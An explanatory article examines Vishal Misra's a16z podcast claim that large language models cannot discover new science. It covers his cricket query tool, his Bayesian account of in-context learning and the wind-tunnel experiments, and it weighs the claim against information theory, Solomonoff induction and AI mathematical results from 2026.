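# Vishal Misra on the a16z podcast: the limits of large language models, new science and AGI

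## What was the episode, and how was it discussed online?

*Columbia CS Professor: Why LLMs Can't Discover New Science* is a podcast episode about the limits of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, released it on its a16z Podcast on 13 October 2025. In a 51-minute conversation, Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, and Erik Torenberg, the show's host, interview Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University. Misra argues that LLMs can recombine and refine what people have already written but cannot produce new science.

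Misra came to AI from computer networking, where he worked on traffic modelling, congestion control and the economics of the internet. He is now Columbia Engineering's vice dean of computing and AI, and Columbia Computer Science describes him as the first person to head that area for the school. Casado has a similar background. The Generalist's *Why a16z's Martin Casado believes the AI boom still has years to run* calls him a pioneer of software-defined networking, in which central software, rather than each device, decides how data moves. He is also sceptical of talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to a16z (2025), he believes debates about it often obscure better questions about how technology creates value. Misra was therefore speaking to someone who shared much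 of his outlook, and the episode is closer to an explanation than a debate.

Misra treats an LLM as a compressed version of an enormous table of how likely each next word is after every possible prompt. He argues that training on human text confines the model to a reduced space of patterns, which he calls a Bayesian manifold. The model is coherent and confident inside that space, but outside it produces falsehoods, or "hallucinations", while remaining confident. He thinks asking a model to reason step by step helps because each small step follows a familiar path. He also argues that the confinement rules out fundamental discovery. In *Language models* (2025), a summary he published three days after the episode's release, he wrote that an LLM trained on physics from before 1915 "will never derive Einstein's relativity", even with unlimited computing power. During the episode he also argued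 that models cannot keep improving themselves without outside information, that progress was levelling off, and that AGI would need a new architecture.

Misra's own summary is the most reliable source for his wording. The automated summary, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), gives his name as "Fischal Mishra" and contains two slightly different versions of his sentence about relativity.

### The basic concepts

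An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict how a text continues, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024), the paper that sets out the table picture, gives 50,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size.

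Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. After "The cat sat on the", the tokens "mat" and "couch" get high probabilities and "courage" gets almost none. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. In Dalal and Misra's example, from a news story about falling stock markets, the model Llama 3 gave "global" a probability of 71% and "US" about 11% after the words "optimism about".

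Bayesian updating is a rule for changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence. Someone holds a probability for a hypothesis H before seeing some evidence E (the prior) and revises it afterwards (the posterior). Bayes' rule gives the revised figure:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Misra likes to illustrate the idea with the word "protein", which might come before "synthesis" or "shake". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a text beginning with "protein" has a 70% chance of being about biology and a 30% chance of being about fitness, and that "shake" comes next in 1% of the biology texts and 40% of the fitness texts. If the next word is "shake", the weight for biology is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the weight for fitness is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that the text is about fitness rises from 30% to 0.12 / (0.007 + 0.12), or about 94%, and words about gyms and exercise become much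 more likely to follow. Misra claims that LLMs do something like this with every prompt.

Misra first wanted to explain in-context learning, which he came across while trying to fix a cricket website. A user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model performs the task on a new case without any change to its weights. This surprised many people when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, because the model could do this even when the task was not in its training data.

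### The cricket database

Misra co-founded the website Cricinfo in the 1990s, and ESPN bought it in 2007. The site's searchable statistics database, StatsGuru, can answer almost any numerical question about cricket, but few fans used it. On The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), his second appearance with Casado, Misra recalled that its web form had something like 20 dropdown menus, 15 checkboxes and 18 text fields. He had complained about it over drinks in New York in January 2020 to Sambit Bal, the site's editor-in-chief, who told him to do something about it himself. Both conversations could easily have taken place, but Bal (2021), in *Introducing AskCricinfo*, traces the project to an exchange on Twitter, in which Misra suggested that someone should build an interface with a new AI tool and Bal replied that he was waiting for Misra to do it.

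Misra used GPT-3 but could not give it the database directly, so he invented a small formal language for cricket queries and had GPT-3 translate English into it. In this language, the question "lowest team total" becomes `{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'sortorder': ['reverse'], 'type': ['team']}`. The language could not have been in GPT-3's training data, since Misra had just invented it.

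He wrote about 1,500 English questions, each paired with its translation. When a user typed a new question, the system searched the collection for the few questions closest in meaning. It placed those questions and their translations in a prompt, followed by the new question, and GPT-3 continued the text with that question's translation. Only a few examples could be included because GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time.

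Dalal and Misra later used Llama 3 to show how much a model's query depends on finding the right examples. They asked for the "highest losing team total" in a tournament. When the examples included a similar question about the "biggest total in defeat", the model correctly wrote `'result': ['loss']`. When they swapped that example for an irrelevant one about hitting sixes, the model copied the closest-looking phrase from another example and incorrectly wrote `'toss': ['lost']`, which refers to the coin toss before the match.

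On the podcast Misra said that the system "worked beautifully", but an account from the time of the launch describes difficulties. Columbia Engineering's *Vishal Misra Develops Revolutionary Search Tool for Data-Hungry ESPN Cricket Fans* (2021) reports that after a few days he found GPT-3 "could solve only 5% of the problem on its own". He got closer to 100% by adding other language-modelling and parsing techniques. To do this, he brought in two former doctoral students and founded a company, Ask Here First. Bal wrote that the task felt hopeless on some days, and that the team gave up on perfection and pursued accuracy instead. The cricket system is a good demonstration that GPT-3 could learn an unfamiliar notation from examples, but the finished product needed much more than GPT-3 and a prompt.

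Misra dates the working architecture to October 2020, although Columbia Engineering reports that he had applied for a patent that September. ESPNcricinfo launched the product, AskCricinfo, in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

### Did Misra invent retrieval-augmented generation?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up material relevant to a question and gives both to a language model. Companies now widely use it to let chatbots answer from company documents. According to the automated summary of the October 2025 episode, Misra "accidentally pioneered" the method. In March 2026 he was more careful, saying that his system was "at least to me" the first known implementation. Casado then referred to "the first implementation" without that qualifier, and Misra corrected only the year, from 2021 to 2020.

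The dates contradict the claim to be first. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, posted *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* in May 2020. The paper named the method and presented a working system. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June, so nothing Misra built on GPT-3 could have preceded the paper.

There is a better case for calling his system early and somewhat different. Lewis and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia passages to supply facts, and they trained the retriever together with the component that wrote the answer. Misra could not train GPT-3 because he had no access to its weights. He retrieved worked examples and pasted them into the prompt to supply a format rather than facts. Many later commercial systems also added retrieved text to the prompt of a model their developers could not modify, and Misra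 had a version of this in use by ordinary people by 2021. That was an engineering achievement, and his argument about science does not depend on whether he was first.

### a16z's support for the work

After AskCricinfo, Misra wanted to know why in-context learning worked, and he needed to see the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. OpenAI's interface once displayed them, but the company removed the option. He and his colleagues then built TokenProbe, a web tool that runs openly available models. It shows the next-token probabilities as a prompt grows, along with their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Misra's students use it for assignments in which they write their own small query languages.

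a16z paid for the computing. Misra thanked Casado on the second episode for a "generous donation" that provided the clusters behind TokenProbe. He then joked that he had "cheated", because he also had access to those processors when he and his colleagues set out to prove mathematically that LLMs perform Bayesian updating. The firm's gift thus seems to have supported the later research as well as the teaching tool.

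Casado told Misra on air that Misra had done "kind of the best work" on how LLMs function, and said that his own understanding of them came from TokenProbe. In the October 2025 episode, one of the interviewers, apparently Casado, called a lecture by Misra at MIT the best talk he had ever seen on the subject. Casado's praise is not an outside assessment, since his firm helped pay for the work and then gave it an audience. This does not count against the mathematics, which other researchers can check. The a16z Podcast's *Columbia CS Professor* page has a general notice that a16z may hold investments in companies discussed on the show, but the notice does not mention the donation.

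### How the argument spread

People repeated the episode's argument online much more than they examined it. In its description, a16z asks whether LLMs can "make new discoveries and move the needle on scientific progress", and it answers no in the title. Misra's department, Columbia Computer Science, promoted the episode as "Why LLMs Can't *Invent* New Science", changing and emphasizing the verb. "Invent" is arguably the better word for his position. In his summary, Misra allows that a model confined to old physics could refine Newtonian approximations and "connect existing results creatively", and many scientists would call some results of that kind discoveries. But he denies that the model could come up with a new conceptual structure such as spacetime.

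That distinction had faded by April 2026, when a summary by Rohan Paul, who comments on AI on the social network X, recirculated the argument. gentic.news' *Columbia Prof* reported that it was "gaining traction on social media" and presented Misra as saying that LLMs cannot generate genuinely new scientific ideas, a broader claim than the one in his summary. The page never mentions the podcast, so its readers could not tell that the argument was six months old or how Misra had qualified it. As a partial counterpoint, the page notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo found new strategies in Go and that its AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but concedes that these systems combine learning with search or other specialised methods inside a narrow domain. They are evidence against a claim about all AI, but Misra's claim was about LLMs.

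There are few substantive replies to the episode itself. People have more actively discussed what Misra published afterwards, especially three papers on Bayesian inference in LLMs and an essay about them, all from December 2025. Casado said the papers "kind of broke the Internet" and went viral on Twitter. He also remembered a backlash against Misra's earlier paper from people who insisted that LLMs are not Bayesian, or that anything can be called Bayesian. Misra attributed some of the backlash to an old quarrel between schools of statistics, but he granted that the critics might have a point, and he presents the later papers as his answer to them.

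Someone started a thread about the essay *Attention is Bayesian Inference* on The Motte, a discussion forum. The poster found it insightful but admitted to lacking the technical knowledge to judge its accuracy. An engineer who had skimmed it complained about the jargon and wrote that the harder such writing is to parse, the more "scammer-adjacent" its author seems, but neither of them discussed the essay's evidence.

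The longest response was *Does this research explain how LLMs work?* (Hall, 2026), in which the podcaster Brett Hall spent 82 minutes on the papers in January 2026. He also discussed an interview with Misra, though his notes do not identify which one. Hall approaches the subject through critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, rather than by accumulating observations. According to his notes, roughly the first half is background on induction, Bayesianism and Popper's alternative.

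Journalists have mostly asked Misra about other subjects. In the press articles on his own list, Columbia Computer Science's *Talks & Media*, he comments on AI regulation, the price war between AI companies, medical records in ChatGPT and underwater data centres. One listed article covered some of the episode's subjects earlier. *WIRED* interviewed him about the cricket tool and his doubts about general intelligence in April 2023, two and a half years before he spoke with Casado and Torenberg.

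## How does Misra's Bayesian model work, and how well is it supported?

The imaginary table in Misra's model has a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, so each row is a next-token distribution. Dalal and Misra use a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, which would give the table 50,000^8,000 rows, or about 10^37,592, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most rows are for gibberish prompts, and most entries in the other rows are practically zero, since hardly anyone follows "protein synthesis" with "convolutional networks". What remains is still far too large to store, and no collection of text covers more than a tiny part of it.

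The system generates text by moving from row to row. From the row for "protein", it moves to the row for "protein shake" or "protein synthesis", depending on which word it picks. An LLM learns only a compressed approximation of the table, which has errors because the training text is incomplete and compression loses detail.

A compressed model also has to produce rows for prompts that were not in its training data. Dalal and Misra explain this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. They prove that nearby embeddings have similar next-token distributions, which lets a model fill in a missing row by blending the rows of nearby prompts. The proof assumes an idealised model in which blending two embeddings blends their distributions in the same proportions. Real LLMs do not quite satisfy this, because they calculate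 probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear function.

The table could describe any system that assigns probabilities to the next token, whether it predicts well or badly, so it explains little on its own. Misra's substantive claim is that LLMs fill in unfamiliar rows by Bayesian updating.

### In-context learning as updating

In Dalal and Misra's account, the training patterns closest to the prompt supply the prior, the contents of the prompt are the evidence, and the next-token distribution is the posterior. If the prompt contains nothing new, the posterior equals the prior.

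To illustrate how quickly this can work, suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the user wants answers in an unfamiliar query language, and that each worked example in the prompt is 20 times more likely to appear if the user wants that language than if not. The odds start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 20 with each example, so the probability rises to about 17% after one example, 80% after two and 99% after three.

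Dalal and Misra work through a similar case, in which a prompt replaces a familiar label A with an unfamiliar label B. After n examples, the expected probability of B is

(β + n) / (α + β + n)

where α and β measure how strongly training favours each label. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.01, the probability of B goes from 3% to 77% after one example and 91% after three. If both values are ten times larger, it reaches only 51% after three. Dalal and Misra use this to explain why larger models adapt faster to unfamiliar labels: they suggest that larger models spread their knowledge over more possibilities and so hold a weaker prior about any two labels. But they chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from a model. The calculation shows that Bayesian updating could produce the pattern, and other mechanisms could too.

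Their experimental evidence comes from testing Llama 3 on the invented cricket query language. They coloured each token by the probability the model gave it, from red for low to green for high. The first translation into the query language is mostly orange and red. By the third, the model predicts the notation with high confidence, and in the final answer the only visible uncertainty is whether to put a space after a comma.

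Dalal and Misra found the same effect in ordinary prose. When they inserted an invented "Fed Chairman Ramesh K Sitaraman" into a news story, Llama 3 later gave the name a high probability where the story needed a comment from the chairman. Both results fit Bayesian updating, but they also fit simple copying of names and formats from earlier in the prompt. They did not calculate the exact posterior, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

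### Entropy, step-by-step reasoning and hallucination

Much of the episode's account of how LLMs behave relies on entropy. For a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. If an LLM gave all 50,000 tokens the same probability, the entropy would be about 15.6 bits.

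A specific prompt usually lowers the next-token entropy. "The capital is" could continue in many ways, but "The capital of France is" has one obvious continuation. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) distinguishes how unusual a context is from how uncertain the next token is. On this view, a good prompt is unusual and leaves few plausible continuations.

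Misra explains chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, in the same way. A model that must give 768 × 34 immediately has to choose among many five-digit numbers, and its training data may never have included that product. It can instead write 768 × 4 = 3,072 and 768 × 30 = 23,040, then add them to get 26,112. Each step resembles many examples in the training data, and each result becomes part of the prompt for the next step. Dalal and Misra present this as a consequence of their model and do not test it. The explanation is plausible for long multiplication, which has a familiar method, but it does not cover how a model finds useful steps for problems that lack one.

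Dalal and Misra's treatment of hallucination has a more serious gap. They suggest that entropy could help detect it, since low entropy means higher confidence. In the episode, however, Misra describes hallucination as confident output away from the learned manifold, and such output would have low entropy. Dalal and Misra prove that entropy falls as a distribution becomes more concentrated, but a distribution can concentrate on a false answer. Entropy can therefore flag some guesses, but not the confident errors that the episode emphasises.

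### The wind-tunnel experiments

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary language, so Misra and his colleagues turned to small artificial tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". Each has a posterior that can be calculated exactly and too many possible cases for a model to memorise. The main measure is the average gap between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the exact posterior.

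In the first task, the model receives a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, revealed one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings. Since no output occurs twice, the correct prediction gives equal probability to every output not yet used. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain, so the prediction's entropy should be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 2.67-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, learned to do this with an average error of 0.003 bits.

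The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The exact method updates the probability of each state after every symbol. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length. On sequences two and a half times as long, the error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small. This is good evidence that the transformer had learned a general updating procedure rather than one that works only at the training length.

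The other tasks test whether a model can find an item's partner in a list of pairs and whether it can estimate a linear relationship from noisy data. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with other kinds of network. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, and what it retains depends on the input. An LSTM is an older design that also keeps a running summary, and an MLP is a basic network with neither attention nor memory.

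| Network | Pairing task: error in bits | Hidden Markov task: error in bits | Lookup task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference has separable parts. All the networks except the MLP can accumulate evidence about something fixed. The transformer and Mamba can also track something that changes, and the transformer is best at retrieving an item by its content. These results depend on the training method, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that better training might narrow the gaps between the networks.

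The precision of the headline results is also fragile. In the table, the transformer's error on the hidden Markov task is about 650 times larger than in the main experiment. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the main experiment used a version optimised for the task, although both versions have about 2.7 million parameters.

In a companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) examine how training could produce this behaviour. They derive how training changes a single unit of attention, the mechanism transformers use to weight earlier positions and combine their information. Attention shifts towards positions whose information reduces the prediction error more than average, and the information at those positions changes to suit the predictions that use it. Each change reinforces the other, so positions become specialised. The researchers compare this to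 expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between assigning data to groups and updating the groups. They call the comparison an analogy, and it does not prove that training always arrives at Bayesian inference.

### What the manifold is

The wind-tunnel papers also give "manifold" a more precise meaning than it has in the episode. Agarwal and colleagues found that the internal representations of the transformer trained on the pairing task lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior, so a representation's position on the curve shows how uncertain the answer is.

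In the episode, "the manifold" means the whole reduced space of patterns that an LLM learns from its data. The experiments do not measure that space or find its edge. A curve that tracks uncertainty is evidence about how a model represents its confidence. Misra's claim that the manifold limits what an LLM can discover therefore needs separate support.

### Do production models do the same thing?

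Misra and his colleagues make a weaker claim for models that people use. In *Geometric Scaling*, Agarwal and colleagues write: "We do not claim that LLMs compute true Bayesian posteriors for natural language." They instead look for similar internal structures in openly available models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The largest of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

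The researchers gave five models prompts with up to eight examples labelling words as positive or negative, and compared the models' uncertainty with that of a calculated Bayesian posterior. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In every model except DeepSeek's, one main direction in the internal representations tracked the calculated uncertainty fairly well. Shuffling the labels removed the effect, so the models were responding to the evidence and not just to the prompt's format.

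DeepSeek-V2-Lite compresses the information that attention uses, and its main direction was almost unrelated to the calculated uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a failure of Bayesian updating in that design. The result also shows that a working language model can lack the structure they were looking for.

In an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with uncertainty from five layers at once. The direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's updating changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it. The geometry alone is therefore not proof that these models work by Bayesian updating.

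In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (July 2026), Dalal, Misra and Parekh ran harder tests of whether transformers can also work out which kind of rule produced the data. In one task, a function on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a shift by a constant or an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. There are only 16 shifts but about 2 × 10^13 pairings, so a few examples consistent with a shift strongly favour one. The exact probability of a shift is 94% after two such examples and 99.5% after three.

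A small transformer came within 0.12 bits of the exact answer, and a larger one came within 0.005 bits. But when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, the error was 1.28 bits, even though each sequence began with a key to the new meanings. Making the model 112 times larger reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. Transformers also failed to detect rules of the form y = ax + b, even with ordinary numbers. But they did very well with f(f(x)) = x, a rule that needs no arithmetic, where applying the function twice returns the starting value. Dalal and colleagues did not try every training technique on the failed tasks, so the failures may not be permanent. The results show that a transformer's ability to match the posterior depends on the calculation required.

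Dalal and colleagues then gave the f(f(x)) = x task to five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but their errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for the small transformer trained on the task. Part of this gap comes from the test, because the exact answer is based on a 50% prior probability that the function follows the special rule, while the models were told only that the function is one-to-one. A perfect Bayesian with a different prior would also score poorly. The measurements were also rough, since they were based on either the five most likely tokens or 20 sampled answers.

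Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 6% to 9% of the answers right this way, while guessing gives about 6%. GPT-4o's direct next-token predictions were right 21% of the time. GPT-4o correctly stated in its written reasoning that the function was one-to-one but missed the special rule. This is a small test with one prompt and older models, but it shows that writing out steps helps only if they include the relevant idea.

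### Are LLMs really Bayesian?

The general idea predates Misra's work. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, using models trained on text from a mixture of hidden Markov processes. Dalal and Misra cite that work and say theirs covers all text generation, not just in-context learning. Samuel Müller and colleagues published *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* the same year. Agarwal and colleagues describe their wind tunnels as the "first empirical proof" that transformers can produce exact posteriors, but their precise comparison of different types of network is the more distinctive contribution.

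A stronger challenge comes from Fabian Falck and colleagues, who tested LLMs for the martingale property in 2024 and found departures from Bayesian behaviour. When the order of the examples carries no information, this property requires a Bayesian's present prediction to equal the average of the predictions they expect to make after seeing one more example. Suppose someone with no initial view about a coin sees seven heads in ten tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, those two figures average 2/3.

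*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes the intermediate position that LLMs behave like Bayesians on average but not in each case. This matters in practice because a user normally supplies examples in only one order, so the answer they receive may not be Bayesian even if the average over all orders is. The wind-tunnel results do not refute these findings, because a network trained on one artificial task can match that task's posterior while a general-purpose LLM departs from Bayesian behaviour on other tasks.

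Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised a different objection to the wind-tunnel papers. They argued that any sufficiently strong predictor would match the posterior on such tasks, because the posterior is the best possible prediction. Agarwal and colleagues themselves prove this premise, showing that the standard training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when a network of any type outputs the exact posterior prediction. A close match is therefore not evidence of a special Bayesian mechanism.

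The experiments are still informative despite this objection, because a particular network may be unable to learn the best possible prediction, as the LSTM's failures and the transformer's trouble with y = ax + b show. The experiments establish that transformers can learn some kinds of exact inference from ordinary training. "LLMs are Bayesian" is a much broader claim, and for general-purpose models the evidence supports only approximate updating on some tasks.

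### The effect of reinforcement learning

Leading LLMs also go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers or successful actions. This changes the training objective. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B 30%. Under cross-entropy, the best prediction is 70% for A and 30% for B. If the only reward is for a correct answer, the best policy is to choose A every time. The model's output probabilities would then no longer show how uncertain the answer is, even if the model still represents that uncertainty internally.

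The proof that the Bayesian prediction is the target of training therefore does not apply to this stage. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that further training can reshape the structures they study. They saw only modest changes in one version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, but expect that more aggressive methods might have larger effects.

The matrix model still applies loosely, because a model trained by reinforcement learning still has a next-token distribution for every prompt. But its rows no longer just estimate how people would continue a text. They also depend on which outputs were rewarded, and a reward can come from outside the original text, such as from a program that checks whether code works. Success in the wind tunnels shows that transformers can learn to update on evidence, but it is little guide to what a large model can learn from that kind of feedback.

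## Why does Misra think LLMs cannot discover new science, and has the claim held?

Misra's argument about science starts from the Bayesian picture and adds a claim about what discovery requires:

1. Training on human text gives an LLM a fixed manifold, a reduced space of patterns.
2. When the LLM answers a prompt, it updates its probabilities and moves within that manifold without changing it.
3. Fundamental science needs a new manifold, because someone has to reject part of the accepted theory and represent the world differently.
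4. LLMs can therefore connect known ideas but cannot create fundamentally new ones.

The a16z Podcast summary of the October 2025 episode quotes Misra as saying "these models navigate, they do not create". He thought that "creating new dots", rather than connecting old ones, would take an advance in architecture.

On The a16z Show in March 2026, Casado suggested why the manifold confines LLMs so tightly, and Misra agreed. In his account, people simplify a complicated universe into theories and write them down, and an LLM learns only what they wrote. If nearly everyone writes X and a little evidence points to Y, Casado said, the LLM will always output X. Misra added that it would treat Y as an anomaly.

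The first step leaves out training on anything except text. The second is roughly true of any model whose weights no longer change. The third changes the meaning of "manifold" from the patterns in a body of text to a scientific theory. A text can state a new theory in familiar words and mathematics. Einstein, for example, wrote general relativity in a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in the 1850s.

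### The Einstein test

Misra's test for AGI is to train an LLM only on older physics and see whether it arrives at relativity. He predicts that it will fail. He gave the cut-off date as "pre-1915" in October 2025 and as "pre1916 or 1911" in March 2026.

The cut-off date matters because Einstein produced two theories. Special relativity, from 1905, makes measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion, and Hermann Minkowski recast it as a theory of four-dimensional spacetime in 1908. General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Training text up to 1911 would already include special relativity and spacetime. Text up to early 1915 would also include Einstein and Marcel Grossmann's 1913 theory, which described gravity through curved spacetime but had the wrong equations. Testing whether a model can abandon Newton's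 absolute space and time would require training text that stops before 1905.

Misra's list of clues that Newtonian physics was failing has a similar problem. Mercury's orbit and the Michelson-Morley experiment, which found no change in the speed of light with direction, did trouble physicists before relativity. But he also lists black holes, which physicists derived from general relativity after 1915, and gravitational lensing, the bending of light by gravity, which astronomers first measured in starlight passing the Sun in 1919.

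Misra noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described the same test at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Hassabis's version is clearer because he specified a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the goal.

The test is hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use to train a modern LLM, and later footnotes and catalogue entries can reveal the answer. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a model called Ranke-4B from scratch on text up to 1913, but they built it for historical research, and it has only four billion parameters. If such a model derived general relativity, that would count heavily against Misra. Until someone can train a much stronger model on old text, a failure would do little to support him, because the model might simply be too weak at physics.

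### Shannon, Kolmogorov and the digits of pi

In March 2026 Misra restated the argument in terms of information theory. Deep learning, he said, is still in the world of Shannon entropy and has not crossed over to that of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. He meant that deep learning finds correlations in data but does not find short programs that explain the data. His example of a short program is Einstein's equation for general relativity, which in suitable units is

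G_μν = 8π T_μν

The left side of the equation describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes matter and energy. The behaviour of black holes, gravitational waves and Mercury's orbit follows from the equation.

Misra also uses the example of the digits of pi, which he says have infinite Shannon entropy but very small Kolmogorov complexity. He is right about the Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print the first n digits for any n, given only n as input.

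The first part is wrong, because entropy is a property of a source, not of a particular string. A source that picks decimal digits at random has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per digit, so a million digits carry about 3.32 million bits, and only an endless sequence carries infinitely many. A source that always prints pi has zero entropy, because its output never varies. Misra's underlying point still holds. A learner that looks only for statistical patterns would remain about 3.32 bits uncertain about each new digit of pi, however many digits it had seen, while a learner that found the program would have no uncertainty.

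The two "worlds" are also closer than he suggests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the standard result that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's outputs equals the source's entropy, up to an additive constant. It also proves that no algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. Misra accepts that nobody has a practical method for finding the shortest program. Einstein did not have one either, but he found a much better description of gravity without proving it was the shortest.

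A more useful question is therefore whether LLMs can find short explanations at all. Small transformers sometimes can. The one trained on the hidden Markov task learned a procedure that still worked on sequences longer than those in its training. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Misra's. It compares models with an ideal that gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. In its test class, the simplest program gets about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex, which is about 17 bits longer. Its main experiments are only indirect evidence about LLMs because they use a deliberately small transformer, so the paper also includes direct measurements on large models.

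### Does "Bayesian" imply "cannot discover"?

That ideal comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described a Bayesian reasoner that treats every possible program as a hypothesis, starts with a preference for short ones and updates on the data. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the reasoner's predictions lose only about 1,000 bits more in total than those of someone who knew the program from the start, however long the predictions continue. Such a reasoner could arrive at theories nobody had thought of through Bayesian updating alone.

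The popularity of an old theory would not hold a Bayesian reasoner back for long either. Suppose theory Y takes 20 more bits to state than theory X, so its prior probability is about a million times smaller. If each new observation is twice as likely under Y, the two theories are about equally probable after 20 observations, and Y is about 1,000 times more probable after 30. Casado's claim that an LLM will always output X therefore does not hold for Bayesian reasoners in general.

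Misra's argument about the data is stronger. An LLM trained on text from 1911 learns to predict what people wrote then, so if nearly all of them wrote X, X is the correct prediction. This limit comes from the training objective, not from Bayesian inference. It weakens once developers train the model to do something else, such as predict measurements or produce proofs that pass a checker.

Nobody can build Solomonoff's reasoner, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. A real model is limited to the hypotheses it can represent and find in the time available. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a practical approximation. The method uses an LLM to propose programs that fit example inputs and outputs, takes the LLM's probabilities as the prior, and works with a weighted sample of the proposed programs. A program the LLM never proposes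 gets no weight, so the LLM's tendencies still constrain the search, but the search covers programs, not just statements people have already made.

Search is probably the more serious limit. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so an LLM gives some probability to every text that fits in its context, including a correct derivation of general relativity. Suppose a derivation is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a 50% chance. The model would need an average of 2^1,000 attempts to produce the whole derivation, which is infeasible. If something could check the text after every ten tokens, the model would need about 1,024 attempts for each piece and about 100,000 in total.

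Real feedback is less helpful than this, because a proof checker confirms that a step is valid but not that it leads to a useful result. Still, proof checkers, software tools and laboratory experiments all give the model information from outside the original text, and reinforcement learning can build that information into the weights. The first step of Misra's argument then fails, because human text alone no longer determines the manifold.

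### What AI proved in 2026

In the October 2025 episode, Misra included "new results, new math" among the things AGI would produce. AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was then solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems had known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

New results came quickly in 2026. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* lists several, including OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if removing any one link never cuts off part of a network, some collection of loops in that network uses every link exactly twice. According to Scientific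 American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the people involved contributed little beyond telling the model not to give up.

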